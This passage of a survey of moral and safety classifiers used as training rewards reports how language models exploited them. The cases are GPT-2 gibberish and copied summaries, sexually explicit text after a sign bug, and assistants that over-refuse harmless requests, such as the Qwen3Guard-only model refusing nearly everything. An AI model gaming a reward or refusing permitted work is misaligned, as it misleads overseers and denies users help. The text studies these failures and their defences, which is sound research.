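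One test for prejudice in Delphi used 8,094 statements that combine 38 human rights with 213 groups of people, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi rejected 1.3% of them, most often for poor or homeless people and people from certain regions. When "have" was changed to "should have", it rejected only 0.2%. The gap may reflect an ambiguity in the test, because "have the right" can also be read as a claim about how the world is. Talat and colleagues criticize the same confusion between description and prescription.

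Jiang and colleagues tried two remedies. They collected new crowd labels for questions that Delphi had answered badly in the public demo, which lowered rejections from 1.3% to 0.7%. They also combined Delphi with ten general moral rules, such as a rule against killing, and had a program search for the verdict that best fits both. This second system can show which rule or judgment led to a verdict. That partly meets the demand for something people can contest, though somebody still had to choose the ten rules.

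The defence is convincing when Delphi is used as a record of opinion. On the yes-or-no and free-form questions in its test data, its answers matched 92.8% of the crowd's judgments, compared with 79.5% for GPT-4, which had not been trained on these labels. The defence is much weaker once the predictions steer an agent. When GALAD learns to steal less, the average American verdict on theft works as a rule, whatever the makers of the classifier intended. Ammanabrolu and colleagues acknowledge part of this when they warn that their agent's values are largely Western and not universal.

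The objection is also incomplete. Talat and colleagues would prefer safety measures that, like seat belts, require no moral judgment from the machine. That works for many products, but someone who builds an agent that can steal has to decide whether to prevent it, and any method of preventing it puts somebody's moral view into the machine. The objection is a good reason to make that decision openly and let people challenge it, but a weaker reason to think crowd labels are a worse basis for it than a developer's own opinion.

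### Moral judgments without crowd labels

Recent work suggests that a classifier may no longer need crowdworkers' labels. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, used language models trained only to predict text. Their method searches for labels without using human judgments. It starts with random labels for a few items, then repeatedly proposes new or changed labels. It favours labels that the model can easily predict from all the other labelled items, and penalises contradictions, such as rating A above B and also B above A.

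For all four models tested, the method's labels matched crowdworkers' labels on at least 81% of 2,024 yes-or-no items from Delphi's data. On the commonsense part of ETHICS, the method raised Mistral-7B's accuracy from 67% to 96% and Llama-3.1-8B's from 65% to 86%. The same two models reached only 60% on the utilitarian items. Models fine-tuned on the method's labels were about as accurate as models fine-tuned on human labels.

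Both datasets had been public for years, so the models' training data may have included some of the answers. Even if it did not, the researchers measured success as agreement with crowdworkers, so a model that does well has learned from web text roughly what the crowd would have said. The objection to treating an average opinion as a moral standard applies equally to such a model, and may be harder to act on because there are no labellers whose backgrounds or instructions anyone could examine.

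Labels can also be consistent but wrong. In the experiment by De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues, a model trained on its own moral judgments became more consistent without judging better. But Alizadeh and colleagues found fewer signs of prejudice when they repeated the human rights test. With their method, the models failed on 4.1% of the statements, compared with about 12% without it and 10% for their chat versions. Delphi still did better, failing on 1.3%.

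## What happens when a learned reward is pushed too far

The agents in the text games used moral classifiers mainly to choose between commands or to select training examples. A language model that trains on a classifier's score for millions of samples has far more chances to find texts that the classifier misjudges. Ziegler and colleagues ran into several forms of this problem at OpenAI in 2019, when they trained GPT-2 on a sentiment classifier's score and on rewards learned from paid labellers. Gao, Schulman and Hilton, also at OpenAI, measured in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) how the quality of a model's text first rises and then falls as training continues.

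### Gibberish with a 99.97% positive score

When Ziegler and colleagues trained GPT-2 on the Amazon-review classifier's score without a KL penalty, the model continued every book excerpt with nearly the same string, which began "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". The average reward was about 8 in log-odds, so the classifier gave this text a 99.97% probability of being a positive review.

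The researchers also tried replacing the KL penalty with a bonus for varied output, but the result was still gibberish. Varied nonsense can earn such a bonus as easily as varied prose, whereas the KL penalty is large for nonsense that the original model would rarely produce. Suppose the original model gives each of a string's 24 tokens a probability of 1 in 10,000. A policy that always writes this string has a divergence of 24 × log 10,000 ≈ 221 nats. At β = 0.1 the penalty is 22, much more than the reward of 8. Weaker penalties allowed more divergence and gave higher rewards but less natural text.

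A model can also exploit a reward while writing fluent text. In the film-review experiment by Ramamurthy and colleagues, the reward was a sentiment score between 0 and 1. PPO raised the average score from 0.49 to 0.61 with a limit on the KL divergence and to 0.85 without one. The model trained without the limit learned to add stock praise, such as "I highly recommend this movie to all!", whatever the review was about. Its perplexity rose from 32 to 41, and the number of word pairs that appeared only once in its output fell by about a third. This training was much shorter than Ziegler and colleagues', so the bounded reward may not be why the text stayed readable.

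### How summaries turned into copies

Ziegler and colleagues also trained GPT-2 to summarise Reddit posts and news articles. Labellers chose the best of four summaries, and a reward model learned from 60,000 such choices. The labellers then preferred the trained model's summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit and 84% for news.

The model had mostly learned to copy. According to OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT-2 from human preferences* (2019), only 29% of the sentences in its Reddit summaries and 2.5% of those in its news summaries did not appear in the source, compared with more than 90% before training. Labellers preferred the first three sentences of the source to the model's summary 55% of the time for Reddit and 60% for news.

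Copying made the summaries more accurate, because a copied sentence is usually true. The researchers checked 30 Reddit and 30 news summaries from the model before and after training. The number of accurate ones rose from 6 to 26 for Reddit and from 6 to 29 for news. Labellers were told to penalise inaccuracy but were given no instructions about copying.

Labellers rejected the human-written summaries even though the researchers considered them accurate and better at conveying the main point. OpenAI concluded that labellers who wanted to work quickly had simply chosen whichever summary copied the source. The reward model therefore learned this shortcut instead of the judgments the researchers wanted.

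More labels from the same people would have reinforced what the reward model had learned. Measuring agreement among labellers would not have revealed the problem either, since people who use the same shortcut agree with each other. The same labelling company also did the final evaluation, so the researchers discovered the copying only by examining the summaries.

### The night the sign was wrong

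During one training run, a code change reversed the sign of the reward. This would normally have produced incoherent text, because the policy would also have received more reward for moving away from ordinary language. But the same bug reversed the sign of the KL penalty, and the two reversals evidently cancelled out, so the penalty still kept the model close to ordinary language. The model therefore learned to write fluent text that labellers would rate as badly as possible.

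The instructions told labellers to give very low ratings to sexually explicit continuations, but the model soon wrote only those, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep and noticed only after training had finished. They later suggested letting any labeller stop a training run, as workers at Toyota can stop an assembly line.

The KL penalty kept the language natural that night, as intended, but it has no term for whether the language is harmless. Frazier and colleagues warned that someone could reverse the labels deliberately, and the accident shows how effective that could be.

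### A large model in place of people

Ziegler and colleagues could describe these failures but not measure how they develop, because that takes far more human judgments than researchers can afford. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced human judges with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model from the InstructGPT project.

Their experiment had four steps:

1. A language model wrote pairs of responses to the same prompts.
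2. The gold model scored both responses in each pair, and the one with the higher score counted as preferred. This produced 100,000 comparisons, of which 10,000 were for testing.
3. Smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, learned to predict these preferences.
4. The researchers optimised the language model's responses against a proxy and tracked the gold model's score.

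They optimised against the proxy in two ways. The first was best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n responses and the one with the highest proxy score is kept. This leaves the model unchanged, but the selected responses have a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n from its ordinary output, or about 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. The second was PPO, which they ran without a KL penalty in all but one set of experiments.

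One of the paper's examples is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With n = 10, a small proxy selected "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. With n = 100, the proxy gave a much higher score to a description of a tornado, but the gold score was −0.34. With n = 30,000, it selected an answer about potholes, with a gold score of 0.55. Gold scores on single questions are this erratic, and the pattern becomes clear only in averages over many questions.

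### Where the two curves peak

On average, the proxy's score kept rising while the gold score rose and then fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence. The gold score, measured from the original model's average, closely followed

- d(a − b·d) for best-of-n sampling,
- d(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning.

The constants a and b are positive and differ between the two formulas. Roughly, a describes how fast the text improves at first, and b describes how strongly the proxy's errors worsen it later. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it still held when they tested it up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement-learning formula must fail close to d = 0, because its slope there is infinite.

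Each peak is where the slope is zero. For best-of-n sampling,

a − 2b·d = 0, so d = a/(2b), and the highest gold score is a²/(4b).

For reinforcement learning,

a − b·log d − b = 0, so d = exp(a/b − 1), and the highest gold score is b·exp(a/b − 1).

(One of the paper's captions gives a/(2b) as the maximum score, but by its own formula this is the distance at which the maximum occurs.)

The best-of-n curve returns to the original model's level at twice the distance of its peak, where the KL divergence is four times as large. The reinforcement-learning curve returns to that level at e ≈ 2.72 times the distance of its own peak, where the divergence is about 7.4 times as large.

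The following example uses invented constants, with a = 1 and b = 0.25 for best-of-n sampling and a = 0.6 and b = 0.2 for reinforcement learning.

| KL divergence (nats) | Samples needed for best-of-n | Gold score, best-of-n | Gold score, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 147 | **1.00** | 0.92 |
| 9 | 22,000 | 0.75 | 1.14 |
| 16 | 24 million | 0.00 | 1.29 |
| 55 | – | – | **1.48** |
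| 225 | – | – | 0.88 |
| 403 | – | – | 0.00 |

Here, sampling more than 147 responses makes the selected text worse, although the proxy's score keeps rising. With reinforcement learning, quality peaks later and higher, as it did in the experiments. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing methods, because reinforcement learning needs much more of it for the same effect.

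The reinforcement-learning peak is also hard to predict because its position depends exponentially on a/b. Raising b from 0.20 to 0.22 moves the peak from 55 nats to 32. A developer who sees only the proxy's score cannot tell when training has passed the peak.

The same curve describes some methods that have no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted it to models trained directly on comparisons, with GPT-4 as the judge of quality. The fit had half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting the training objective for response length did not prevent the decline in quality.

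### Why the gold score falls

Random errors in the proxy would not be enough to explain the fall. Suppose the proxy's score is the gold score plus an independent error, and both follow bell curves. Each extra point of proxy score then brings, on average,

Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(error))

points of gold score. If the two variances are equal, half of every gain is real. The gold score rises more slowly than the proxy's, but it never falls.

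Gao and colleagues think the fall comes mainly from responses that no longer resemble the proxy's training data. If longer answers are usually better in that data, the proxy may learn that longer is always better. This does little harm until the policy writes answers longer than any in that data, so a test on ordinary responses would miss the error.

### What larger classifiers and more labels buy

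Larger proxies allowed more optimisation and reached higher gold scores. For reinforcement learning, the coefficient a could be held constant across proxy sizes, while b fell steadily as the proxy grew. Policy size mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from training than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started out better, but both peaked at almost the same divergence.

More labels helped too, but only above a minimum. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than guessing, which gives a loss of 0.693. Repeating the same data barely helped. One pass over 2,000 comparisons gave a loss of 0.686 and four passes gave 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655.

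Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of more labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons from a 70-billion-parameter gold model, and picked the best of up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. The highest gold score was roughly a constant plus a multiple of the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for one using the square root of M. A formula using log M fitted almost as well, at 99.0%.

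Under either formula, the returns from adding comparisons diminish quickly. Going from 600 to 6,000 comparisons improves the result slightly more than going from 6,000 to 60,000, although the second step needs ten times as many new ones.

Aouad and colleagues also derive this growth from a simplified model in which the true rewards of different responses are independent and follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The average gain is then at most

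σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } ),

where K is the KL divergence and p is the share of all possible responses that suit a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further divergence cannot raise this limit and only adds opportunities for exploitation. Doubling the number of labels therefore justifies only about log 2 ≈ 0.7 nats of extra divergence. The experiments involved no human labels and did not train a policy, so this is a rule of thumb that still needs testing in real training.

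### What the KL penalty did and did not buy

In separate runs, Gao and colleagues varied the strength of the KL penalty. At any given divergence, the penalty raised the proxy's score but not the gold score. The penalty also made training settle at a smaller divergence, which affected the gold score in the same way as stopping early.

According to this result, the penalty prevents gibberish by keeping the policy from going too far. It doesn't lead the policy to better text along the way. Stopping early is still useful, especially in an unattended run, but someone has to choose the strength of the penalty without seeing the gold score. The researchers warn that the finding may depend on their training settings. PPO also limits each step, which slowed the policy in every run, including those without a penalty.

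### How far this applies to toxicity and value classifiers

None of these studies fitted the curves to a toxicity or value classifier, and there are three reasons not to transfer the numbers.

A toxicity score usually lies between 0 and 1, whereas the proxies' scores had no upper limit and rose roughly in line with d. With a KL penalty, a bounded reward also limits how far the policy can move. The optimal policy must do at least as well on the training objective as the original model, which pays no penalty, so

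β × KL divergence ≤ rise in the average reward ≤ 1.

At β = 0.1, the divergence at the optimum cannot exceed 10 nats, but there is no such ceiling when the reward is log-odds. Even with a ceiling, the text can get worse. In the earlier example of three completions, the policy at β = 0.05 produced worse text than the original model, although its divergence was 2.6 nats, far below the ceiling of 20.

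The training data also differ. Gao and colleagues' proxies learned from the policy's own responses, so they were most reliable when optimisation began. A toxicity classifier trained on news comments may be unreliable from the start on a chatbot's answers or a story, in which case the peak would come earlier. Perspective, for example, agreed with human readers less often on GPT-2's text than on web pages. But toxicity may be easier to recognise than overall quality, so a classifier may need fewer examples to learn it. BERT learned to distinguish Goofus from Gallant using about 700 sentences, well below the threshold of 2,000 comparisons.

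The gold model is also only a stand-in for people. Its score is correct by definition, so the experiment cannot include errors in the labels themselves, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge. Such errors are one of the two main problems with crowd labels. A gold model with the summary labellers' shortcut would have given steadily higher scores as copying increased. Similarly, a gold model trained on labels that penalise African-American English would give a policy a higher score for avoiding the dialect.

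In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the proxy's score was still rising long after the gold score had peaked. The same general pattern probably holds for toxicity and value classifiers, because it requires only a classifier that becomes less reliable as the text changes. Training until the classifier's score stops rising, as SENSEI did, is therefore risky.

### Using several classifiers

If a policy exploits one classifier's peculiar errors, a second classifier may not share them. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes three ways to combine the scores of several reward models:

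- take the average;
- take the lowest score;
- take the average and subtract a multiple of the variance, so that disagreement costs reward.

Suppose three classifiers score a veiled insult's harmlessness as 0.99, 0.99 and 0.60, and all three score a polite remark as 0.80. The insult has the higher average (0.86), so using the average as the reward still favors it. Using the lowest score favors the polite remark, since the insult then gets only 0.60. Subtracting a multiple of the variance from the average also works if the multiplier is above about 1.8.

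Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles of reward models did better than single reward models. The benefit was greater when the members were pretrained separately than when they differed only in the last stage of training. But even the more varied ensembles did not stop exploitation completely, because all their members shared some errors.

This is a serious limitation for toxicity classifiers, many of which were trained on the same Jigsaw labels. If all of them score "I am a gay man" as toxic, they agree, so no way of combining their scores will reveal the mistake. Taking the lowest harmlessness score can make the bias worse, because a harmless sentence about a minority then gets the score of whichever classifier is most biased against it.

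Ensembles also need more memory and computation, as *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) points out. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists variants that need less, such as putting several output layers on one shared network or averaging the parameters of separately trained models. Members that share most of a network are more likely to make the same errors.

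### Collecting fresh labels during training

Another defence is to keep labelling the policy's current outputs, so that the reward model can learn from new exploits. Ziegler and colleagues retrained their reward model 19 times during a run. Labellers preferred the resulting summaries to those of a model trained on a fixed set of labels, by 64% to 36% for Reddit and 65% to 35% for news. (The paper's introduction gives 71% for Reddit.) Fresh labels made no difference for positive book continuations.

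The researchers warn that differences between training runs could account for some of this gain. The labellers with the copying shortcut also judged the results, and the copying emerged in runs with fresh labels. New labels can correct a reward model that predicts the labellers' preferences wrongly, but they will still contain any mistake the labellers make consistently.

Labelling during training also made quality control harder. Answers had to come back within about 30 minutes, and the researchers often discovered a drop in label quality only after a run had ended. They recommended alternating between labelling large batches and training with a fixed reward model.

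Gao and colleagues used their curve to estimate what such rounds could achieve. If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k and start with a fresh proxy, the total gold score is

k · (d/k) · (a − b·log(d/k)) = d(a − b·log d) + b·d·log k.

The last term is the gain from relabelling. With the illustrative constants above, four rounds over a total distance of 10 would raise the gold score from 1.4 to 4.2. Such a large gain is a reason for caution, because the formula assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances add up, and the researchers tested neither assumption.

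### Detecting exploitation after training

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR3*, try to find and repair exploitation in a model after training. They first train a new reward model to tell the trained model's responses from those of the original model, which gives an estimate of what training rewarded. They then split this estimate into thousands of small components and look for those unusually active in known examples of exploitation. In one case, these components included restating the question and adding unnecessary caveats.

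The total contribution of these components identified exploited responses fairly well, ranking an exploited response above a normal one 86–91% of the time in three kinds of test, compared with 68–72% for the original reward. A simple length check reached 79% on overlong answers, but simple checks did much worse on the other two kinds of test.

For the repair, the researchers retrained the model with a penalty on the suspicious components. The first two columns below come from a test with a known true reward, and the other two from a test for excessive caution.

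| Method | True reward | Gap between proxy and true reward | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO on the proxy | 3.52 | 1.86 | 23.4% | 89.8% |
| PPO with a KL penalty | 3.78 | 1.42 | 18.2% | 88.2% |
| InfoRM, an earlier defence | 3.95 | 1.08 | 14.5% | 90.5% |
| IR3 with a penalty | 4.38 | 0.41 | 8.2% | 91.2% |

The last two columns are especially relevant to safety classifiers, because a model can score well on such a classifier by refusing too much. The repair removed about two thirds of the unnecessary refusals without making the model more likely to answer harmful requests. However, the comparison includes only one strength of KL penalty, and the "true" reward is again a model's score.

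Beigi and colleagues need about 100 to 500 examples of exploitation to find the suspicious components, so someone must already know what the exploit looks like. Collecting examples is feasible for long-winded answers and needless refusals, but much harder when a model has stopped writing about a minority, because no single response shows that it has.

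## Chat assistants trained against classifiers of broken rules

Unlike a model that only continues web text, a chat assistant has to be useful as well as inoffensive, so developers combine a harm classifier with a second score for usefulness. DeepMind added the two scores together to train Sparrow, while Safe RLHF, from Peking University, maximised usefulness subject to a limit on harm.

### Sparrow's 23 rules

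DeepMind, then Google's sister company, presented the research chatbot Sparrow in *Building safer dialogue agents* (2022). Amelia Glaese and colleagues built it on Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, and let it search the web. They wrote 23 rules for it, according to the newsletter article *Google’s Rule-Respecting Chatbot*. For example, Sparrow should not make threats, use stereotypes or pretend to be human.

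Paid participants supplied two kinds of labels. In one task, they chose the best of several replies, and a preference model was trained to predict their choices. In the other, they were given one rule, tried to get Sparrow to break it in conversation, and then judged whether it had. A classifier trained on these judgments took a rule and a dialogue and estimated the probability that Sparrow had broken the rule.

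People have less room to disagree about whether a chatbot claimed to be human than about whether a comment is toxic, because the question is much narrower. The labels also describe Sparrow's own replies. Deliberate probing produces more violations than ordinary conversation would, so Sparrow's developers avoided the shortage of examples that Wulczyn and colleagues faced on Wikipedia.

Apart from scaling and a few fixed deductions, the reward for a reply y was

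r(y) = r_pref(y) + Σᵢ log P(rule i kept | dialogue, y),

where r_pref is the preference model's score and the sum runs over the rules. A rule that Sparrow has almost certainly kept (99%) costs 0.01, an even chance of a violation costs 0.69, and a near-certain violation (99%) costs 4.6. The logarithm therefore punishes clear violations much more than doubtful ones. But because the reward is a sum, a popular reply can make up for a risky one. A reply with an even chance of breaking a rule does as well as a perfectly safe reply if its preference score is 0.69 higher.

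After Sparrow was trained, participants who tried to make it break a rule succeeded 8% of the time. The newsletter reports 20% before training, while DeepMind says the original model broke rules roughly three times as often, which would be about 24%. People judged whether Sparrow had broken a rule, so the improvement does not depend on the classifier's output. But they applied the same rules as the people who had labelled the training data, so they would have missed any harm the rules do not cover.

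Sparrow also became more useful. Participants found its answers to factual questions plausible and supported by evidence 78% of the time, compared with 61% for the baseline.

Social bias got slightly worse. Winogender uses sentences about people in various occupations to test whether a model relies on gender stereotypes. A model scores 1 if every reply reinforces a stereotype and −1 if every reply challenges one. Chinchilla scored 0.06 and Sparrow 0.10. If no replies were neutral, these scores would mean that 53% of Chinchilla's replies and 55% of Sparrow's reinforced a stereotype.

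The change is small, but it occurred even though one of the rules forbids stereotypes. A likely reason is that the classifier judges one dialogue at a time. A single reply that assumes a nurse is a woman hardly looks like a violation, and the bias becomes visible only over many replies.

### Why refusing pays

Over-refusal, or turning down harmless requests, is the form of reward exploitation to expect from a model trained against a harm classifier, because a refusal is almost never harmful and requires no knowledge of the subject.

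*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that many of the models Anthropic trained gave the same exaggerated replies to anything remotely sensitive. For instance, they recommended therapy whenever a user expressed the slightest displeasure. The reward came from a preference model trained on comparisons of both helpfulness and harmlessness, so including helpfulness in the reward was not enough to prevent this.

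The researchers blame how they collected their labels. In the conversations about harm, crowdworkers tried to provoke bad behaviour and then chose the *more* harmful of two replies. The preference model learned from these labels what to avoid, but not what a good reply to a harmful request looks like. A model could score very well with "I can't answer that", which only requires recognising a harmful request. A better reply might explain why the request is harmful or try to talk the person out of it, but the data contained little guidance on how to do so.

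The scores fit this explanation. The trained model's replies to harmful prompts scored near the top of the range in the preference data, while its replies to ordinary requests scored in the middle. Training on a larger share of ordinary requests partly solved the problem.

Whether raters count evasiveness as harmless also depends on their instructions. For *Constitutional AI* (2022), a later study, Anthropic instructed crowdworkers to prefer a thoughtful reply to an evasive one if both were similarly harmless. With this instruction, the harmlessness ratings of a model trained on human feedback fell in the later stages of training, and the researchers suspect this was because the model was becoming more evasive. Raters without the instruction might have seen the same change as an improvement.

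Refusals can also spread from harmful requests to harmless ones that resemble them. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) traces this to training updates that make a model more likely to refuse a harmful request but also raise its preference for refusing similar harmless ones. A classifier can therefore cause over-refusal even if it never gives a harmless answer a low score.

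### Separate questions about help and harm

Annotators who give a single preference label must decide for themselves how to weigh helpfulness against harm. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) asked annotators to judge the two separately. A local data company recruited about 200 candidates, and the 70 who passed a test did the labelling.

The annotators first checked each answer against 14 categories of harm, such as hate speech, privacy violations and self-harm, and labelled it safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. They then ranked answers to the same question twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. A complete answer to a dangerous question could therefore rank above another answer for helpfulness but below it for harmlessness.

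Annotators agreed more often when they judged helpfulness and safety separately. They agreed 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% when they gave one overall preference. When the researchers checked a sample of the labels, they approved at least 90% of those from separate judgments and less than 80% of those from overall preferences. Agreement was still modest. If annotators always had to choose one of two answers, they would agree 50% of the time by guessing, so 66.5% is a third of the way from chance to full agreement.

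The labelling scheme came from *BeaverTails* (2023), an earlier dataset from the same group. In that dataset, a model's helpfulness scores did not correlate significantly with the safety labels, which suggests that annotators can largely judge helpfulness and safety separately.

### A cost with a meaningful zero

Dai and colleagues trained an ordinary reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a "cost model" on the harm labels. For two answers, of which y₁ is the more harmful, the cost model C minimises

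−log σ(C(y₁) − C(y₂)) − log σ(s₁C(y₁)) − log σ(s₂C(y₂)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), and s is +1 for an answer labelled harmful and −1 for a harmless one. The first term gives the more harmful answer the higher cost, as in any preference model. The other two push harmful answers above zero and harmless ones below it.

A cost can be interpreted for a single answer, unlike a score learned only from comparisons, because the safety labels fix zero as the boundary between harmless and harmful. A cost of 2 means a predicted 88% chance that the answer is harmful, and a cost of −3 means about 5%.

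The comparisons also add information that a plain classifier lacks. When the researchers used an ordinary safety classifier as the cost, as in Sparrow, training reduced harm much less. One plausible reason is that a yes-or-no label doesn't distinguish a slightly harmful answer from a very harmful one, so the policy gets little guidance on how to improve.

### The constraint and its multiplier

Ideally, every answer would have a cost below zero. Reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee that, so Dai and colleagues limited the average instead:

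maximise the average of R(y), subject to: average of C(y) + d ≤ 0.

R is the helpfulness reward, and d sets how strict the limit on the average cost is. The researchers used d = 0 in the first round of training and d = 3 in the next two, so the average cost had to be −3 or lower in those two rounds.

During training, the policy maximises R − λC, divided by 1 + λ. The multiplier λ is the weight of harm, and it changes according to

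log λ_new = log λ + α · λ · (average cost + d).

When the average cost is above the limit, the bracket is positive and λ rises; below the limit, λ falls. Dividing by 1 + λ stops a high multiplier from overwhelming the KL penalty.

The following example uses the settings from the third round (λ = 1 at the start, α = 0.04 and d = 3) with invented costs. The policy chooses between a detailed answer (helpfulness 4, cost 2) and a cautious one (helpfulness 1.7, cost 0). The last two columns show R − λC.

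| | Average cost | Average cost + d | Multiplier λ | Detailed answer | Cautious answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 1.00 | **2.00** | 1.70 |
| Step 1 | +2 | +5 | 1.22 | 1.56 | **1.70** |
| Step 2 | −5 | −2 | 1.11 | **1.78** | 1.70 |

In step 1, the policy's answers are too harmful on average, so the multiplier rises by 22% and the cautious answer becomes the better choice. By step 2, the average is well within the limit, so the multiplier falls and the detailed answer is the better choice again, even though its cost of 2 means it is probably harmful.

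A limit on the average cost can still allow harmful answers. If 90% of answers have a cost of −4 and 10% have a cost of +6, the average is −3 and the policy meets the limit, although one answer in ten is almost certainly harmful. Needless refusals with very low costs can also offset the high costs of harmful answers elsewhere.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds that Safe RLHF doesn't formally guarantee that the trained model meets even the limit on average cost. It proposes a method that guarantees this with high probability. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes another successor that constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of the average.

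### What three rounds of training achieved

Dai and colleagues started with Alpaca-7B, a small open assistant, and ran three rounds of training. In each round, they collected new labels on the current model's answers and trained new reward and cost models. From the second round, they added prompts that researchers had written to expose the model's weaknesses.

The crowdworkers judged 53.1% of Alpaca's answers to the evaluation prompts harmful, but only 2.5% of the final model's. In human evaluators' comparisons, the final model scored 364 Elo points above Alpaca for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. Elo is a rating system from chess, and on its usual scale these leads mean that people would prefer the final model's answer about 89% of the time for helpfulness and 80% for harmlessness. With OpenAI's GPT-4 as the judge, the figures are 80% and 82%.

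These gains are large by human judgment, so the policy did not just learn to score well on the cost model. But the constraint does not explain all of the improvement, because each round also added new labels and prompts. Alpaca was also a weak assistant, which left much room for improvement. Many of the evaluation prompts were about harmful subjects, so the results do not show how often the final model refused harmless requests.

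The cost model's task also became harder. It distinguished safe from harmful answers 95.6% of the time in the first round, but only 84.5% and 85.9% in the next two. A probable reason is that the trained policy no longer produced the most obvious cases and the new prompts led to subtler ones.

### A sum or a constraint?

Dai and colleagues compared Safe RLHF with a fixed weighted sum by also training models on R − νC, using seven values of the weight ν from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less made the models helpful at the expense of safety, while weights of 5 or more made them safe at the expense of helpfulness. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance, but GPT-4 still judged the results of Safe RLHF to be better.

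In theory, the two approaches can lead to the same policy. With a KL penalty of strength β and a limit that the policy can meet, the best policy under the constraint is

π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp( (R(y) − λ*C(y)) / β ),

where λ* is the value at which the multiplier settles. A fixed sum with ν = λ* has exactly the same optimum. The advantage of the constraint is that training finds the weight automatically. The researchers tried no fixed weight between 2 and 5, so a sum with a better-chosen weight might have matched their result.

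The developer still has to choose the limit on harm, but a limit is easier to interpret than a weight. An average cost of −3 means roughly the same thing whatever the scale of the helpfulness reward, whereas a weight that suits one reward model can be far too high or low for another.

The constraint also reduces the incentive to refuse. Under a fixed sum, lowering an answer's cost from −3 to −8 always raises the total reward by the same amount, even though both scores indicate a harmless answer. Under a constraint, the multiplier falls once the average cost is within the limit, so extra caution adds less and less to the reward. In the third round, Dai and colleagues' model was already safe enough, and training mostly preserved its harmlessness instead of increasing it. A very strict limit would remove this advantage, because the multiplier would keep rising until refusals scored higher than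 answers.

### A harm classifier on its own

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) tests a reward with no term for usefulness. Qwen3Guard is a safety classifier built from a language model. Its developers used it to train Qwen3-4B, an assistant with 4 billion parameters, using only harmful prompts. With the "guard-only" reward, the assistant received 1 if Qwen3Guard classified its answer and any reasoning as safe, and 0 otherwise.

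The "hybrid" reward used a separate model's helpfulness score, but capped it at −10 for unsafe answers and at −5 for refusals. A refusal thus did better than a harmful answer but usually worse than a safe and useful one. The developers avoided using Qwen3Guard to measure safety afterwards, and relied on two other models, WildGuard and the much larger Qwen3-235B. The results without step-by-step reasoning were as follows:

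| Model | Safe, by WildGuard | Safe, by Qwen3-235B | Refusals | Win rate on general requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 64.7% | 47.5% | 12.9% | 9.5% |
| Guard-only reward | 100.0% | 99.7% | 96.6% | 8.5% |
| Hybrid reward | 98.1% | 86.5% | 5.3% | 10.7% |

The guard-only model refused almost everything, with a refusal rate of 96.6%. The report does not specify whether this rate covers the whole test set, which had 2,000 harmful and 210 harmless prompts, or only the harmless prompts. If it covers the whole set, the model refused at least 135 of the harmless prompts, or 64%.

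This failure barely showed up in standard tests. The win rate on general requests fell by one percentage point, and scores for mathematics, programming and science hardly changed. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) found a similar problem with tests of reward models. Those trained only on harmlessness did best overall but fell behind on tasks where an appropriate answer is better than a refusal, so developers who look only at an average can miss the problem.

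The hybrid reward largely solved this problem, but its safety gain is less certain. WildGuard rated 98.1% of the answers safe, while Qwen3-235B rated only 86.5% safe. The two judges' ratings of the guard-only model were nearly the same, presumably because flat refusals are easy to classify.

### Products, minimums and separate prompts

Later methods make it harder for safety to compensate for a useless answer. OpenAI's Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, multiply a safety score by a helpfulness score, both between 0 and 1. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) uses the lowest of three scores for safety, usefulness and honesty on harmless prompts, while giving priority to safety on harmful ones. An invented example with two scores shows the difference:

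| Answer | Safety | Helpfulness | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasive | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.10 | 0.1 |
| Careful and useful | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 0.72 | 0.8 |
| Detailed but harmful | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.00 | 0.0 |

All three rules rank the careful answer first, but the sum does so only while its weights are balanced. If a developer multiplies the safety scores by 10, the evasive answer's sum is 10.1 and the careful answer's is 9.8. The same change doesn't affect the order under the product.

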